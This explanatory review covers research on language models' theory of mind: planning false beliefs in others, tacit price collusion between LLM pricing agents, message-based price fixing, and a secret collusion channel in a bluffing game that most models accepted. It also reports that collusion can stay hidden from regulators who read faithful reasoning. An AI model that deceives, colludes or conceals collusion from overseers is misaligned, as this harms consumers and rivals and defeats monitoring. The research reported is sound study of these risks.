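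Suppose a model must make Liam believe that Ava thinks a laptop is in the drawer, when she knows it is in the cabinet. The model can put the laptop in the drawer while both watch, send Liam away and then move the laptop to the cabinet in front of Ava. If it sent Ava away instead and moved the laptop in front of Liam, he would correctly believe that she still thought it was in the drawer. To choose between these plans, the model has to work out what each character will think the other has seen, which is a second-order problem.

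The researchers combined 24 basic goals into 120 tasks and set each one in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Of the resulting 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. Forty people also attempted the tasks, using a visual interface that let them drag characters and objects.

For every task, the researchers also wrote a story that brought about the same beliefs and asked the models about it. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the percentage of tasks each passed, with the first column calculated from the differences and variances in the paper:

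| Respondent | Creating only true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Answering questions about the false-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

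The two oldest models, both called Haiku, created true beliefs about as reliably as people did but almost never created false ones. True-belief tasks may therefore require very little theory of mind. If the characters stay together, they all see what happens, and the model doesn't have to plan which events each one misses. Slater and colleagues argue that these tasks still require theory of mind, because the model has to make sure the characters see the relevant events.

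The paper regards the greater difficulty of false beliefs as good news for safety, since it suggests that models are better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. But it acknowledges that the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, at 8 points, than for the Haiku models, at more than 85.

On the false-belief tasks, both models and people did best on goals that concerned only facts, such as where an object had to end up. Older models did worse on second-order beliefs than on first-order ones, but newer models and people found the two about equally difficult. The second order may add little difficulty to some of these goals, because when Liam and Ava watch an object move together, the effective order is only 1.

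Adding goals made the tasks harder for every model and for people. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, each additional basic goal cut the odds of completing a false-belief task by more than half. A plan has to satisfy all the goals at once, and an action that creates one belief can interfere with another.

This helps explain why three of the models were much better at answering questions than at acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered all the questions for 370 of the 440 false-belief tasks but completed only 148 of the tasks. GPT-5 had no such gap, completing 74 tasks whose questions it had failed and failing 62 whose questions it had answered correctly. The researchers suggest that training models to act as agents may help them with problems presented as actions.

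GPT-5's lead over people is harder to interpret. The participants had to pass two practice tasks, but they had less reason to try hard than someone with money at stake. GPT-5's success also varied more across settings than theirs did, which suggests that the model relied more on a task's wording or context.

Being able to create false beliefs helps an agent exploit an opponent, but the agent also has to recognise which beliefs are worth creating. In the auction example, A should visit the appraiser when B isn't around, so that B thinks she is uninformed. GPT-5 could probably plan that visit if someone gave it B's movements and told it what B should believe, but A would have to recognise for herself that this belief was worth creating.

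The characters in these tasks are also very easy to exploit. They go wherever the model sends them without asking why, and the model can always tell what each of them has seen. A real bidder whom A kept sending out of the room might suspect that she was hiding something.

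## Does collusion between language models rest on beliefs about beliefs?

Language models that set prices can also collude. Unlike Q-learning programs, they write out their plans, so an experimenter can read the predictions about a rival in those plans, replace the text and see whether the price changes.

### Two sellers that keep notes

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) puts GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning. Two copies of the model each set one firm's price for 300 periods. Before each decision, a copy receives its own cost, both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It isn't given the demand formula or told that its rival is a program, and it can't send messages. The model has no memory between periods, so each copy writes down plans and insights to read in the next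 one.

The instructions told the model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. They came in two wordings:

- P1 repeated that the model should not do anything that undermines profitability.
- P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments, and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more.

The researchers ran the market 21 times with each wording of the instructions, P1 and P2. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 with P2. They were higher with P1, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits were close to a monopolist's. When asked, models given P1 also said that a lower price usually sells more, so P2 had not taught them anything new. It probably just drew their attention to undercutting.

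The result extends beyond GPT-4. Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 runs with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79.

### Replacing the notes

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They returned to an early period of a finished run and replaced one copy's notes with a single sentence, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". The copy then chose a new price, which they compared with its original one. They did the same with sentences that recommended undercutting.

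| Inserted sentence | Price change in P1 runs | Price change in P2 runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

The average increase is about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Both tests involved deleting the notes, but prices moved in opposite directions, so the deletion can't explain both rows. The content of the sentences therefore mattered. Each kind of sentence had less effect where the instructions already pushed the model the same way.

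It is less clear that a belief about price wars caused the increase, because all three inserted price-war sentences also gave advice. A model could follow the advice to avoid drastic cuts without expecting a war. Instructions that led to more mentions of price wars also didn't always lead to higher prices. In a third wording, Fish and colleagues added to P2 that earlier profits are better than later ones. Plans were then 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as under P2, and about as likely as under P1, but the average price stayed at 1.69.

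### A forecast of what the rival will do

If a price war is what the models fear, they only need a zero-order model to fear it. Deeper models would produce different notes:

| Model of the competitor | What a seller might write |
|---|---|
| Zero-order | "If I cut my price, the competitor will cut too" |
| First-order | "The competitor will think my cut is permanent" |
| Second-order | "The competitor doesn't know that I noticed its cut" |

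None of the seven sentences that Fish and colleagues inserted mentions what the competitor thinks. The themes that best distinguished P1 plans from P2 plans were about actions, such as sustaining a price, reacting to the competitor, undercutting and exploring. The researchers conclude that their agents believe the opponent rewards high prices and punishes low ones. An agent can hold that belief about its opponent's strategy without attributing any beliefs to the opponent.

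The models have little reason to form beliefs about each other's beliefs in this market, because every price is public and neither seller can cut its price unnoticed. To test whether such beliefs ever matter, an experimenter could insert sentences like those in the table, without any advice, and compare the resulting prices.

The forecast may also be wrong. Fish and colleagues estimated how strongly each seller's price followed both sellers' previous prices. In P1 runs, when one seller cut its price by one cent, the other's fell by about a tenth of a cent in the next period. The second seller's price also depended on its own previous price, so the drop faded gradually and totaled about a fifth of a cent across all periods.

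That is too little to deter a small cut near the monopoly price. At that price, neither seller's profit changes if both change their prices by the same small amount, so a seller gains as much from cutting its own price by a cent as it loses when its rival cuts by a cent. Retaliation would therefore cost a seller only about a fifth of what it gained from the cut. This estimate is rough and based on ordinary price movements, and a seller might react more sharply to a large, deliberate cut. If it is right, the sellers keep prices high partly because they overestimate each other's reactions. The firms in Cho and Williams's model made a similar mistake and also profited from it.

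### Sellers that differ

Sellers that expect retaliation may still fail to collude if they have different goals or data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The researchers made a seller patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which it had to maximise profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
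|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient seller and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The results on patience fit the theory of trigger strategies, since later punishment can't deter a seller that ignores later profits. A patient seller only has to predict that an impatient one will undercut it. Fish and colleagues' third wording had no such effect, perhaps because it stated only a mild preference for early profits.

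The difference in data comes closer to private monitoring. In Keppo and colleagues' theoretical model, a seller with poor data can't reliably detect a price cut, so it can't credibly threaten to punish one. A better-informed seller with a first-order model of its partner could exploit this, because it would realise that the partner might not know about a cut. But prices could also fall because the poorly informed seller had less information to respond to. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify how the language models reason. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping one seller's data poor in every run and telling the other seller about it in only half of them.

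*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026), a study of models from different companies, showed that the seller who raises prices isn't necessarily the one who benefits. Lee created markets of four firms run by the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, with reasoning set to a minimum. When all four firms used the same model, Claude sellers achieved 79% of the possible profit gain from collusion, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers achieved none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

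Mixing the models did not lower profits overall. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Prices never settled when two of the four firms used GPT.

In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest price, and the others settled a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only about one time in five. Undercutting can be very profitable. If all four firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per period, but a firm that drops from 2.05 to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08 each. A seller can learn from past prices how often Gemini retaliates, without reasoning about what Gemini believes.

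Language models can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which language-model firms with persistent memory did this without exchanging messages. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. A firm could do this by pursuing its own profits, since it earns least from the product where its rival has the cost advantage.

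### Bringing prices down

If sellers collude because of what they expect to earn, changing their payoffs should work better than telling them not to collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested this with DeepSeek-V3.1. Without any intervention, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of P1 runs and 29% of P2 runs. Garra then tried three remedies:

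- A warning in the instructions reduced prices but did not eliminate overpricing.
- Deducting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging brought P1 prices close to the competitive level.
- Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect, and pushed prices below the competitive level for that market.

Lee describes a similar result by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the instructions did not. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responds to being told to avoid collusion. None of these remedies shows how deeply the sellers reason, because damages make a high price less attractive to any profit-seeking seller.

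In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) instead changed the sellers' preferences. They trained one version of GPT-4o on choices that maximise its own payoff, and another on choices that also take into account what would happen if everyone acted the same way. When the instructions encouraged collusion, the original model charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. When the instructions encouraged competition, the moral version charged well below the competitive price.

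The moral version's low prices are surprising because a seller that asks what would happen if both sellers acted as it did, and considers only their profits, should choose the monopoly price. The training may have taught the model to consider customers, or just to avoid anything that looks like greed. In either case, prices changed even though the training did not target how the model represents its rival's beliefs.

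*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that a model's written reasoning can accurately reflect its behaviour and still not reveal collusion, so regulators who read it could miss the collusion.

### Agents that can talk

Messages let agents ask each other what they would otherwise have to infer. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. Buyers and sellers submitted sealed offers, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price. The agents had to maximise their profits and could send private messages, but the instructions didn't suggest what to write.

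Many sellers used the messages to fix prices. One run by DeepSeek R1 wrote, "Set min ask 66 to maintain profit. Cost 65. Avoid undercutting." The message gives the seller's cost and proposes a price, so the other sellers don't have to guess them. Grok 4 suggested that the sellers take turns getting the high bid. These messages are about what each agent should do, and an agent needs only a zero-order model to write them. Claude Opus 4's message, "We need firmer commitment to 85+ asks", comes closer to modelling the other sellers' minds because it expresses doubt about their intentions.

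Another model, o3, reviewed the logs and rated the evidence of illegal conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores don't measure whether the agents kept their agreements or how far the agreements raised prices. Some of the highest scores went to sellers that had arranged a trade with a buyer. In one case, Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they traded at 52. Such a deal shuts out rival traders and defeats the purpose of a sealed auction, but it is also ordinary bargaining.

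An open exchange reduces the need to reason about nested beliefs because it can establish all of them at once. Suppose one seller writes to the other two, "Let's all ask 85", and both agree where all three can see. Each seller now knows the plan and knows that the others know it. In the terms of *Beyond Belief Nesting*, the effective order is 1, even for a question about what one seller thinks another thinks the third will ask. Without messages, a seller that saw a rival ask 85 would have to work out whether this was an invitation or a mistake, and whether the rival expected anyone to recognise it as an invitation.

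A seller might still lie in its messages by agreeing to ask 85 and then asking 84, which works best if the others believe the promise. A first-order model would help it judge whether they do. But the agents can see past trades, so they can respond to a broken promise in later rounds without deciding whether to trust the next promise.

### A secret pact at the card table

Private information matters more in Liar's Bar, a bluffing game that *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) adapts for language models. Four players take turns placing one to three cards face down and claiming that the cards match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. Normally, a player has to use its own hand and the history of play to guess whether a claim is true.

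The researchers offered one player a secret channel for talking to a partner and described it as unfair to the other players. The channel opened only if the partner also accepted. Ten of the twelve models tested accepted at least 98% of these offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude always accepted and Qwen accepted 58% of the time.

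Four small models then played with the channel open and exchanged 1,869 messages. Of these, 79.6% revealed the sender's hand, 73.7% contained a pact not to challenge each other, and 73.6% picked out a target. The partners' average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points a game, although they bluffed only slightly more often.

The pact saves the partners from guessing each other's cards and from considering what the other knows. A player who has promised never to challenge her partner will let his claims stand whether or not she believes them. The belief-free strategies for secret price cuts also made a partner's private information irrelevant, but they did so by keeping each seller indifferent between its options, whereas the pact only requires both players to keep their promise.

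Results from a second tool support this explanation. The tool gave both partners strategic hints, including one not to challenge each other, but did not let them talk. They also challenged less often, and the scores were more unequal than in games without a tool but less unequal than in games with the channel. The partners therefore benefited from a shared rule even when they couldn't reveal their hands.

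The pact probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the partners' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. While all four players remain, at most one partner sits directly after the other and could challenge them. The partners must therefore also have challenged outsiders less often, unless most of the challenges came after other players had been eliminated. Since losing a challenge hurts the challenger and these models had been challenging almost every claim, they may have gained just by being more cautious.

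The experiment also made collusion easier to start. Zeng and Rudzicz supplied the channel and told each partner that the other had agreed, so neither had to infer who would be willing to collude. The partners would need theory of mind only to hide the alliance from the other players, who don't know about it but might notice that two players never challenge each other. Hiding it would take a first-order model of what those players suspect.

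### Partners that reason to different depths

Partners who can't talk may have to predict each other, and reasoning more deeply doesn't always help. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents choose repeatedly between options A and B. Both earned 5 points if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same. They fixed how deeply each agent reasoned, using a numbering close to that of de Weerd and colleagues.

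Suppose both agents have just chosen A and can remember only the last round:

| Agent's order | What it expects its partner to choose | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A again | B |
| 1 | B, as a zero-order partner would | A |
| 2 | A, as a first-order partner would | B |

Two zero-order agents switch to B together, then switch back together, and never score. Two first-order agents both stay with A and also never score. A zero-order and a first-order agent choose differently every time and earn the maximum of 75 points. A first-order and a second-order agent do equally well, because the second-order agent makes the same choices as a zero-order one.

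Mu and colleagues therefore call two agents aligned when their theory-of-mind orders differ by one, and misaligned when the orders are equal or differ by two. Alignment also helped in tasks that required more planning. In one such task, two agents had to cross a grid without blocking each other. Aligned pairs took about 6 steps on average, while misaligned pairs took between 23 and the maximum of 30.

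The researchers also designed an agent that adapts to its partner. It predicts the partner's next action at each of the three orders, checks the predictions against what the partner does, and relies on the order that has been right most often. It thus infers the partner's depth of reasoning from observed actions, much as de Weerd and colleagues' agents used past predictions to set their confidences. The researchers report that their agent coordinates well with different kinds of partner.

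Different orders of theory of mind also help agents collude when they need different roles. Sellers who take turns winning an auction have to agree on who goes first, and one firm has to raise its price before another can follow. If each waits for the other to lead, collusion doesn't start. In Keppo and colleagues' pairing of a larger and a smaller model, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. But when sellers only need to choose the same high price, identical reasoning can help, as it did for the identical bandit algorithms that Douglas and colleagues studied.

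The agents in Mu and colleagues' tasks also always receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. In a cartel, however, a seller that correctly predicts its partner will keep charging the high price has also learned when to undercut that partner. An adaptive agent could therefore use the same prediction to join a cartel or to cheat on it.

The same problem arises with prompts that tell agents to think about others. Lee reports that Riedl (2025) measured coordination in groups of language models that couldn't communicate, and found that it depended on the prompt's design. Riedl's experiments included prompts to think about the other agents. An agent can follow such a prompt by predicting what the others will do, without considering what they know. In a pricing market, a seller given this prompt might realise that its rival will retaliate, which would support collusion,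 or that its rival won't notice a secret discount, which would undermine collusion.
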